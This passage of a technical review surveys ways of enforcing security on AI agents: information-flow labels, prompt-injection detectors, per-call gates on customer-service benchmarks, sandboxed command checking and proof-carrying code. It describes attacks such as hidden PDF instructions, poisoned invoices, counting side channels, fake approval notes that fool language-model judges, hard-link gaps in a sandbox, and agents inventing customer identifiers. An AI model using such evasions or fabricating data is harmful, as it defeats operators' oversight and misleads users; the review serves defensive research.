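One way to limit label creep is to split the work among several agents, so that reading a secret affects only some of them. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls and spread them across 5 to 20 agents. Some calls brought in sensitive data, and any agent that received such data stayed sensitive for the rest of the task.

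They measured the share of tool calls that either brought in sensitive data or ran while the agent was sensitive. That share is only a proxy for lost usefulness, since a real policy might allow many of those calls.

The arrangement of the agents had a small effect. With 5 agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, sending every message through a central coordinator raised the measure by about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal network, which links exactly those agents that need each other's results. A ring raised it by about 3 points. Linking every agent to every other did as well as the ideal network, but someone has to monitor all the links, and their number grows from 10 with 5 agents to 190 with 20. Adding agents helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents.

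Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent the loss. This is true in their model, but partly by definition. If 10 of 20 calls bring in sensitive data, the measure can't fall below 50%, and the simulation can't relax labels. The informative finding is that even an ideal network would have gained only a few points over the other designs in their five-agent tests.

### False alarms in "Ghost in the Agent"

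In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how often FIDES, a label-based system, mistakes harmless cases for real flows. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks, and untrusted data influences a sensitive action in half of them. In the 200 harmless scenarios, an agent may still read untrusted data and later take a sensitive action, but the data doesn't influence that action. FIDES raised a false alarm in 106 of these, or 53%.

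A false alarm here means that a detector reported a flow that didn't happen, not that an agent failed to finish its job. A real policy might have allowed many of the flagged actions.

The test also may not have reproduced FIDES faithfully. Cai and colleagues describe FIDES as a detector that treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as strong evidence of a flow. They gave it the benchmark's list of sources and actions but say little else about how they ran it. Their version missed 92 of the 200 real flows, including 40 in four frameworks where it reported nothing. A system that labels everything its planner has read shouldn't miss so many flows, so the version they tested was probably incomplete or poorly connected to those frameworks.

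Other misses reflect a real weakness in the detector, which caught only 5 of the 30 flows that passed from one session or agent to another. In one scenario, an agent saves a confidential forecast to its memory and uses it in a report days later, after the label has disappeared. SPA avoids this by storing each value with its label and restoring the label when a later plan uses the value.

Cai and colleagues' own tool, NeuroTaint, raised only 16 false alarms and missed 13 real flows. It compares the wording and meaning of the source with those of the action. If they don't match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have done the same thing without the source. NeuroTaint is far more accurate on this benchmark, but it isn't sound, because each answer is an estimate. An attacker could look for the kinds of flow it misses. It examines logs after the agent has acted, so it can't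 prevent those actions.

### Relaxing labels under rules

Gregory and colleagues argue for declassification, which means relaxing a label under controlled conditions. APPA does this with rules the operator registers in advance. When APPA blocks an action, it gives the agent a list of registered remedies that might clear the block. The agent may be able to complete a missing step, get approval for this one call, run the data through an approved filter, or have a temporary copy of itself do the risky reading.

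Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that reads a public issue tracker and then updates an internal database. If the agent read the tracker itself, the agent's label would become untrusted and APPA would block the update. Instead, the agent starts a temporary copy of itself to read the tracker. The copy may return only a ticket number and a severity and component chosen from fixed lists. APPA checks that the answer has this form and discards everything else the copy wrote. If the operator has decided to trust answers of this form, the original agent keeps its label and can update the database.

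This makes it very hard for an attacker to pass on an instruction. With 10,000 possible ticket numbers, four severities and eight components, the copy can return only 320,000 answers, none of which can contain a command. But an attacker who fools the copy can still make it report a critical fault as minor. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this and place the decision to trust such answers in the trusted base.

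An approval from a person or program with the necessary authority covers one exact call and doesn't carry over to the next. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even a model under an attacker's control can't execute a call with an unmet requirement unless the operator has given someone the power to waive that requirement. Approvers can still make mistakes, especially if they are language models themselves.

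APPA also has to take into account the data that a call will read. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A monitor that checked only the agent's label before the call would allow the email, because the agent hadn't yet read the ledger. APPA adds the ledger's label to the agent's before checking whether to allow the call.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes. Its protection had only a small effect on task success on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office jobs. APPA completed 88% to 90% there, depending on the model, while comparable agents without the protection completed 90.0% to 92.5%. Attacks against those unprotected agents succeeded 30% to 39.5% of the time.

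The remedies explain most of this. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed the list of remedies from an agent that used GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 35.0% of the Bench-Corp tasks instead of 88%. When they removed only the temporary copies, it completed 56.5%. None of the tested attacks succeeded against either version or against the full agent.

The 1,320 episodes are repeated runs of only 44 task designs across the two benchmarks, so these results are less certain than they would be with 1,320 separate designs. If we count each design once, the absence of successful attacks is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. The attackers also didn't adapt to APPA, and Bench-Corp seems to be the team's own benchmark. Its tasks have clear rules about who may receive what, which many real jobs lack. On AgentThreatBench, the other benchmark, two versions of FIDES that the team set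 up completed more tasks than APPA with one of the three models, though some attacks succeeded against them.

### Harm that the checks allow

All these guarantees assume that data can reach an outsider only through the channels the system tracks. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. Each request looks harmless, but whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the requests.

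CaMeL and SPA also trust the user's request. In the Anthropic exercise where a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, a planning model would have received the instruction from the user and put it into the plan. A policy on login credentials could still have stopped the leak if someone had written one.

A planning model with harmful aims would be a more serious problem. In SPA, any fixed value that the planner writes into a plan gets the same label as the user's request. If the planner made up an email address, the label check would treat it as the user's choice. Girrens and Wang exclude such model failures from what SPA defends against. ELBA's guarantee covers a hostile model, but only for properties that the types express. A bibliography agent could still deliberately mislead its user using only real DBLP entries.

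Harm can also come from false information that contains no instructions. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that stores the details of an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent pays the attacker even though it follows the right plan. A policy can prevent this by blocking payments to any account number that comes from an outside document, but it would also block payment of honest invoices unless someone confirmed the account.

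When an agent's output goes to a person, there may be no later action for a policy to stop. Tallam and Miller imagine a PDF with a hidden line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. The agent includes the line in its summary, and the user follows it. CaMeL tracks where the summary came from, but it doesn't check whether the text is true or safe to follow.

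## Checking each tool call: safety and task success in agent benchmarks

CaMeL and ELBA control agents that write programs. Many agents instead propose one tool call at a time, such as a refund or an email, and read the result before choosing the next. A gate is a runtime monitor that either lets each proposed call run or blocks it and returns an error message to the agent. Whether a gate can be both sound and complete depends on the rule it enforces. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how gates affect task success.

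### Three rules for one assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user, under three rules:

1. Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a daily cap.
2. After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.
3. It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

To enforce the cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent Ana $450 today, the gate allows a transfer of $40 but blocks one of $60. A blocked transfer doesn't count towards the total, because no money moved. The revocation rule is even simpler, since the gate only has to record whether the user has revoked access. A gate can apply both rules exactly if its clock and records are right.

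For the third rule, the gate can look up the recipient on the list, but whether an email contains personal data depends on what the text means. For example, "the man who runs the bakery on Mill Street" may identify someone without naming him. The gate therefore needs a judge, usually a language model, that reads the proposed call and scores how likely it is to break the rule. Ray calls such a condition a semantic predicate. "Semantic" here refers to the meaning of a text, whereas in Rice's theorem it refers to what a program does when run.

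Suppose the gate had a perfect judge for every such question. Ray proves that the gate could then be both sound and complete for a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and an algorithm that consults the judges can decide whether a given sequence of actions has already broken it. This result closely resembles Amer and colleagues' theorem about runtime monitors, but Ray's gate blocks single actions and leaves the agent running. In a stricter version of Ray's theorem, the gate can store only a fixed number of values and a set of counters, which is still enough to enforce the cap and the revocation rule.

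Ray gives "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" as an example of a rule that no gate can enforce in this way. As with payments and receipts, the gate has to allow or block the payment before it can check whether a confirmation will follow, and it can't hold the payment back as an edit automaton could. An operator could avoid the problem by giving the agent a single tool that makes the payment and sends the confirmation.

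Checking the rules themselves can also be undecidable. Some rules use counters that can go down as well as up, such as a balance that refunds reduce. Ray proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such set of rules, whether the rules would ever block anything, because two such counters can simulate any computer program. The question is decidable if the counters only go up and the rules compare each one only with fixed limits, as the daily cap does. Undecidability affects people who want to analyse the rules in advance, but a gate can still enforce the harder rules one call at a time.

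### Results on τ-bench

Several teams have used τ-bench to measure the effect of gates. In this 2024 benchmark, the agent works in customer service for an airline or an online shop, and a language model plays the customer. The agent has tools that read and change a database, and a written policy that requires it, for example, to confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. At the end of each task, the benchmark compares the database with the correct final state. The test set has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, and a revised version, τ²-bench, has nearly the same number.

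An agent can leave the database in the correct state and still break the policy, for instance by issuing the right refund without checking who asked for it. Researchers therefore also measure safe task success, which counts only tasks completed without a violation.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging results, with safe task success under 5% in most settings even when a verifier blocked up to 94% of non-compliant actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports full compliance and a small gain in safe task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that a few simple gates raised task success considerably. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports no violations and, on average, 1.7 times the safe task success of the best competing method.

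| Study | Model | Tasks | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GLM-4-9B | τ-bench airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | τ-bench airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kamath and colleagues | GPT-5 | τ-bench | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ-bench | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini | τ²-bench airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
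| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-5.2 | τ²-bench airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | τ²-bench airline | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-bench airline | 52.0% | 88.0% |

The figures from Reddy and colleagues count every task that ended with a correct database, while the others measure safe task success. The teams also used different simulated customers and defined violations differently, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

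### Agents that fail with or without a gate

Sah and colleagues compared a plain agent with two versions that added a planner and a verifier, one of which also gave the verifier the written policy. A single model played every role in all 2,970 episodes. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, which is the "tax" in the paper's title. The team reports that agents recovered from a block at most 21% of the time, and almost never in some retail settings.

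The gate doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low scores. Without any verifier, safe task success was already between 0% and 2.6%. Adding the verifier with the policy barely changed overall task success. It rose from 22.7% to 23.3% for GPT-OSS-20B on the airline tasks, and fell from 28.7% to 25.3% for GLM-4-9B.

The recovery rates seem less alarming when compared with the agents' ordinary success rate. In the versions with a verifier, agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes without any rejection or tool error, and in 18.7% of episodes with a rejection but no tool error. One of the near-zero recovery rates is also based on only three cases.

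With GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the verifier blocked 94% of non-compliant proposals, yet the team's audit found a violation in about 97% of the tasks the agent completed. These two results are harder to reconcile. The verifier was itself a language model, so it wasn't a sound check. After three rejections in a row, the system ran the agent's last proposal anyway, but this happened in only 28 episodes, so the verifier probably approved most of the violations that got through.

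The most common violation was using a customer or order number that the agent had made up or had no source for. In one example, a customer declined to give identifying details, and the agent tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text has difficulty establishing where a number came from. They propose giving this check to a program that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the session. A gate could apply this rule exactly, since the rule doesn't need a judge.

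### Why blocking a call can complete a task

In τ²-bench, the airline's cancellation tool carries out any well-formed request, including one the policy forbids. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation that is no longer eligible, and falsely claims to have booked it this morning. In the correct final state, the reservation still exists. If the agent believes the claim and cancels the reservation, it fails the task, but no tool reports an error. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures were silent in this way.

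A gate that looks up the real booking time blocks the cancellation, which leaves the database in the correct state. On one such task, where the claimed booking time was false, agents with gates succeeded in all 16 runs, while agents without gates succeeded at most once in 16. Blocking can raise task success because the benchmark scores the final state of the database, and sometimes the correct final state is the original one.

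The team wrote four gates, each a short piece of ordinary code. The gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks five times out of five, up from 8%. The gain for gpt-5.2 is less certain, because the team didn't repeat that experiment and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

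Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls and was right every time. The baggage-fee gate blocked 42 calls, but a correct solution makes 40 of them. These false rejections happened because the gate didn't match the benchmark's definition of a correct booking. Undecidability did not cause them, since both rules are simple enough for a program to check exactly. The system also allows a call if a gate's code crashes, so even the correct gates are sound only while they run properly.

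The gates helped much less where they had nothing to prevent. The retail tools in τ²-bench, for example, already refuse many forbidden changes. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. This difference could be due to chance, although an error in one gate had blocked some corrected requests. Blocking a call also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find another way to complete the task. In one airline task, the agent kept proposing changes that the gates rejected, and it failed all five runs.

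### What the agent can do after a refusal

The systems also differ in what happens after a block. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, makes the model generate a different call. Developers write rules about the sequence of calls. For example, before opening an order, the agent must have looked up the customer's identity and found that the order belongs to that customer. When the model proposes a call, a solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) checks whether the call history, with this call added, can still satisfy the rules. Agent-C discards the call unless the solver confirms that the rules can still be satisfied.

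If the operator runs the model directly, Agent-C can return to the start of the call and steer the model towards a different one. With a commercial model, Agent-C has to query the model again. If several attempts fail, Agent-C adds an error message to the agent's context and lets the agent continue. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the history compliant.

In one test of Agent-C, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, which the policy forbade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions, but without a gate it tried to make the refund anyway. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

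Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The modest gains in the table count only compliant completions, so some may come from tasks that the agent had previously completed by breaking a rule, and the total number of completed tasks may not have risen. The gain was much larger for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, whose safe task success on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. A weak model can therefore benefit a good deal when the check is exact and the system helps it find another call.

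Agent-C also accepts rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, close it", but it can't force the model to close the file. If the model tries to finish before closing it, Agent-C can only end the run in an error state, and the theorem about complete runs doesn't cover that case. Ray's payments and confirmations raise the same difficulty.

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, gives the agent a plan to return to. Before the agent calls any tool, it writes a plan as a small program with branches, and Dafny, a program verifier, checks every path through it. For example, a plan to cancel a customer's reservation fails if it checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours but not whether any of the flights have already been flown. The planner gets a specific error message and can try again, up to eight times.

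A monitor also checks every tool call, because the agent may depart from a verified plan and some plans never pass verification in full. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan.

Soteria's gains don't depend on how we count violations. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the retail tasks, or 46.5% if we exclude those with a violation. With Soteria it completed 90.4%, all without a violation. Three other guardrails lowered the model's overall retail completion rate to between 35.1% and 44.7%, though their effect on the airline tasks was mixed. So a gate can greatly reduce the useful work even a strong model does. Soteria's main drawback is its price, about $0.80 per airline task with Opus compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent.

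Checking the plan in advance contributed less than one might expect. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, He and colleagues added the parts of Soteria one at a time:

| Configuration | Safe task success | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 10 |
| Verified plan with reusable sub-plans | 50% | 12 |
| The same, with the monitor | 60% | 0 |

The monitor eliminated the violations and brought the largest single gain in safe task success. The comparison doesn't include the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell how much the plan helps an agent recover from a block. Similarly, Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain from their gates may come from the message explaining why a call was rejected, rather than from the block itself.

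### What counts as a violation

Soteria's record of no violations is good evidence that its monitor works, but it can't show whether the monitor's rules leave out a requirement. He and colleagues counted violations of the same formal rules that the monitor enforces, so a monitor that works will always score 100%. They wrote these rules from the benchmarks' policies in a few hours each, with help from a language model, and corrected some of them while auditing the results.

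Violation rates seem to depend heavily on what each team counts. He and colleagues found that an unguarded GPT-5.4-mini committed no violation of their rules in 86% of retail tasks. Sah and colleagues found in their audit that GPT-OSS-20B used an unsupported identifier in about 94% of its retail episodes. The difference between the models probably explains only part of such a large gap.

He and colleagues also tested 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files and documents. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, so safe task success rose while total completion fell. Whether safe success or total completion matters more depends on the rules. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, but a user might be happy with a correct file that the agent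 never reread.

The most pessimistic study thus used the weakest agents, which completed at most 29% of their tasks, and a verifier that missed violations. On the measures in the first table, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better on τ-bench or τ²-bench with exact gates than without them. These results come from two customer-service settings that suit gates unusually well, because much of the policy can be written as conditions on a database.

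### When only a judge can apply the rule

For a rule like "never email personal data to strangers", the gate needs a threshold for the judge's score. A stricter threshold catches more violations but also blocks more permitted calls. Ray shows that, for any given information about a call, there is a minimum rate of false rejections for each rate of missed violations. Combining judges or adding rules can't lower that minimum unless they bring in new information.

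Small miss rates also add up over a long task. If a judge misses 5% of violations and an agent attempts ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, assuming the misses are independent. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge could miss at most about 0.5% of violations.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were malicious. For each judge, Ray used half of the instructions to set a threshold that would guarantee a chosen miss rate if future violations resembled those in the sample. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything.

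The small sample seems to explain that result. In the standard version of this method, a judge that catches all n violations in its sample can guarantee a miss rate no lower than 1/(n + 1). Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, so the lowest rate it could guarantee is 5.6% or 5.3%. Both are above the 5% target, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. With 19 violations in the sample, a perfect judge could have met the target.

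With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, an open model, missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. The sample again led to a strict threshold, because a single miss in it would have broken the guarantee, so the threshold had to catch every violation in it. The judges also saw the instructions without the context that a gate would have in real use.

Context can make a large difference to a judge that can use it. In another test, Ray gave judges 123 pairs of tool calls. The calls and instructions in each pair were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. A 3-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 56% of pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 97%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

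Judges can also be manipulated in a way that a running total of payments can't. Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. For eight of the eleven judges tested, the note raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points.

To measure the effect on real work, Ray ran an agent with 7 billion parameters through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate, and again with each of two judges:

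| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller judge prevented most of the attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do, so the agent completed about 30% fewer tasks. The gate with the larger judge reduced task completion very little, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. These are small models, and a better judge could improve the trade-off between safety and task success. Even so, no threshold would make a fallible judge both sound and useful if violations sometimes look exactly like permitted calls.

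Gates also caused some attacks to succeed. When Ray compared 389 tasks run with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five only with it. After a block, an agent tries something else, which may be worse. Ray proves that two systems can have equally accurate judges and behave identically without a gate, yet differ once the gate is on, because one stops after a block and the other proposes a new violation. So recordings of an agent working without a gate can't show how well the gate will perform.

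### Effects hidden inside scripts

A transfer tool receives the recipient and the amount as arguments, so the gate can read them. But a coding agent may propose a call like `python cleanup.py`, and the gate can't tell from the command alone which files the script will read or where it will send them, so it can't apply even an exact rule about them.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gets these facts by first running the command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds its network traffic at a proxy. From these records it works out a list of simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file", and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows them, Tether applies the changes to the real machine and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards the copy.

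Suppose an agent may read a confidential list of servers but must not send it to an outside website. The agent takes three steps:

1. It uploads `report.txt`, a harmless status report.
2. It copies the server list into `report.txt`.
3. It uploads `report.txt` again.

The first and third commands are identical, so a gate that checked only the command would have to treat them alike. Tether allows the first upload, marks `report.txt` as sensitive after the copy, and blocks the second upload.

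Tether can't track data inside a script's memory, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as if it may contain data from the first. This over-approximation causes false rejections. For example, when an agent searches every file on the machine for a word, the search also opens the secret files, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work, sometimes with a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those 74 runs, the agent had edited a protected file that the task didn't mention, which an operator might well want to know about. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs.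 With Tether's policy, Auto Mode blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught slightly fewer attacks. Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

The 4.7% is probably optimistic, because the team refined its policy on runs from the same benchmarks until the policy stopped blocking too many harmless ones. Replaying recorded runs also can't measure task success, since the recorded agent never reacts to a block. Ray's results suggest that this reaction matters.

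The guarantee also depends on Tether translating operating-system requests into the right actions. The team had an AI agent attack Tether on ten small tasks, and 40% of the attacks on an early version succeeded. Some used gaps such as hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded. Each gap had a definite cause that the team could fix, but the lack of successful attacks on ten tasks doesn't prove that no gaps remain.

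The 100% figure also covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Tether can't yet analyse background processes and databases, so it would have to block them or ask the user. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content. For example, an agent might make a malicious change to a code file it has permission to edit, and the operating system would record it in the same way as an edit the user asked for. The team suggests adding a language model to classify such changes, but Tether's guarantee would then hold only as long as the classifier was right.

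## Proofs supplied by the AI: proof-carrying code and guaranteed safe AI

A gate or verifier usually has to determine on its own whether a program is safe, and it rejects the program when it can't. With proof-carrying code, whoever wants the program to run must supply a proof that it is safe, and the receiver only has to check the proof. In *Return of the Theorem*, a talk on controlling AI agents, Meijer (2026) compares this to Sudoku, where filling in a grid can be hard but checking a finished one is easy.

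### Necula and Lee's packet filters

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted to let an operating system's kernel run programs from untrusted sources. Their main examples were packet filters, which check each incoming network packet to determine whether an application should receive it.

The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. A packet filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forwards, so it always finishes. The policy also lists facts that the kernel guarantees, such as a minimum packet length of 64 bytes, and the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use. The method then has three steps:

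1. The producer writes the program and runs a fixed procedure that turns it into a logical formula. The formula states that every read and write is allowed whenever the kernel's guarantees hold.
2. The producer finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the program.
3. The kernel computes the formula again from the code it received and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the program runs without further checks.

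In a simplified version of one of their examples, the kernel gives a program the address `a` of a table entry. The entry has a tag at `a` and a value at `a + 8`. The program may read both, but it may change the value only if the tag isn't 0.

```
tag   = read(a)
value = read(a + 8)
if tag != 0:
    write(a + 8, value + 1)
```

The formula for this program requires both addresses to be readable, and `a + 8` to be writable if the tag isn't 0. Each part follows directly from the kernel's guarantees, so the proof is short. Without the `if`, the formula would require `a + 8` to be writable whatever the tag was. That doesn't follow from the guarantees, so nobody could prove it.

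Tampering with the code usually changes its formula, so the old proof no longer proves it. If the altered program still passes the check, it still obeys the policy. A digital signature offers less protection because it only establishes who produced the program, and a producer can sign an unsafe program.

Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters of 8 to 47 instructions. Checking each proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalents under a standard interpreter, which checked memory accesses at run time, and about 25% faster than filters with software fault isolation. For one filter, the faster running made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. Their network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so this took roughly 1 second and 28 seconds respectively.

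The proof checker was about five pages of C. The trusted base also includes the policy and the procedure that produces the formula, but not the program that searches for proofs.

Finding the proofs was harder. The problem is undecidable in general, and Necula and Lee's own prover, which they called a toy, sometimes needed a programmer to add facts about arithmetic. Another of their programs, a 39-instruction checksum routine, contained a loop, and they had to write its loop invariant (a statement that is true on every pass through the loop) by hand. They considered this the main obstacle to automating the method.

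A producer who can't find a proof can add a runtime check. If the program tests an address just before using it, the proof becomes easy, but the program runs a little slower. The producer therefore has to deal with incompleteness, either by putting more effort into the proof or by accepting a slower program. An eBPF developer also has to rewrite rejected programs, but can't give the verifier a safety argument that it failed to find.

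### Why a more capable agent might lose less

Suppose P is the set of safe programs. A fixed checker accepts a proof for every program in some set C. A particular agent can find proofs for only some of these programs, which form a set F. If the checker is sound, then:

```
F ⊆ C ⊆ P
```

A more capable agent finds more proofs, so F grows and there are fewer false rejections. C stays the same because the checker hasn't changed, so the agent is no more able to get an unsafe program approved.

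A sound proof checker is equally safe with weak and clever agents, which is unusual in the oversight of AI. A language model that judges tool calls may work well with a weak agent but fail with one clever enough to mislead it.

F can never grow beyond C, which always omits some safe programs, but an agent can usually do the same job with a program it can prove safe. Meijer's rule for agents is that every action is unsafe until proven safe, and he recommends that an agent whose plan fails the check write another.

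The argument fails if the checker has bugs that a capable agent could exploit, or if the agent chooses the statement that needs proving.

### Models that write proofs

In 1996, the shortage of proofs was a serious objection to proof-carrying code. Language models have since become much better at writing them, mostly in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus (which is for Rust) leave most of the proving to an automatic solver, and the author adds hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the complete proof, which people, models or automated tools can write.

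*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) collects 12,504 formal specifications and tests whether nine models can write programs and prove that they meet the specifications. The tests covered over 2,000 tasks in each of Dafny, Verus and Lean, usually with five attempts per task. The share of tasks solved by at least one model was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, and no single model matched these rates.

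*VeriContest* (2026) is a harder test of 946 competitive-programming problems in Rust. Given a correct program and its specification, the best model found a Verus proof about 14% of the time in a single attempt. Two later studies let models run the checker and revise their proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) used a library for Coq, a proof system similar to Lean. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the VeriContest problems, including 61 extra ones, into 1,325 Lean theorems.

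| Study | Task | Best single model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny program and proof | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Verus program and proof | GPT-5 | 30.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Lean program and proof | GPT-5 | 17.9% |
| *VeriContest* | Verus proof for a given program | GPT-5.5 | 13.8% |
| Kan | 318 Coq lemmas | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | 1,325 Lean theorems | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% |

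The tasks and rules differ too much for the table to show a trend. Feedback from the checker, in particular, makes a large difference. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest published Verus proofs, it proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts.

Another of their experiments tests the argument about capability more directly, because it changes only the model and keeps the checker and theorems fixed. They chose ten theorems and ran each model at five levels of reasoning effort. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none in 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at the lowest setting and all ten at every other setting. GPT-6 Luna proved none at the two lowest settings, three at the middle one, and eight at the two highest. Ten theorems is a small sample, but the differences are large and in the expected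 direction.

The full run can also be read as measuring false rejections. An online judge had accepted every program, and each had a published proof in Verus, so a failure to prove one in Lean would have rejected a program already known to be correct. Claude Opus 5.5 had no such failures. But the benchmark includes only programs that had already been proved, which makes it a favourable test. For 27 problems, the team also had to rewrite part of the program or its specification because their tools couldn't handle features such as floating-point numbers or hash maps. Serbanuta and colleagues built the tool and use it for customers, so independent replication would be valuable.

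The proofs took 4.3 minutes and cost $1.35 each on average. That is very little time and money for a program people will run for years. Meijer says regenerating a rejected plan costs nothing, but an agent that needed such a proof before each of a hundred actions would spend about seven hours on proofs. Proofs for simple plans, such as those in Soteria, would probably take less time.

Models have also proved properties of longer algorithms. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes using Claude Code, with human review, to verify more than thirty published algorithms, including a difficult test of how well connected a graph is.

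### Proofs of the wrong statement

A valid proof can be almost useless if the statement it proves is weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 provably meets this specification, even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 when the correct answer is 7.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often a proof establishes less than people might assume. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for producing verified Python with Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples on a standard set of coding problems, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what the result must be. Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program finishes, but it hadn't proved that the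 answer was right. Most of the programs did pass ordinary tests, so the mistake was to treat Dafny's acceptance as proof of correctness. A plausible reason the postconditions were missing is that the example in the method's prompt had none, but the study didn't separate this from other possible causes.

Their own system requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Faulty tests or the translation of verified code into Rust may have caused some of these failures, so these figures aren't exact rates of bad specifications.

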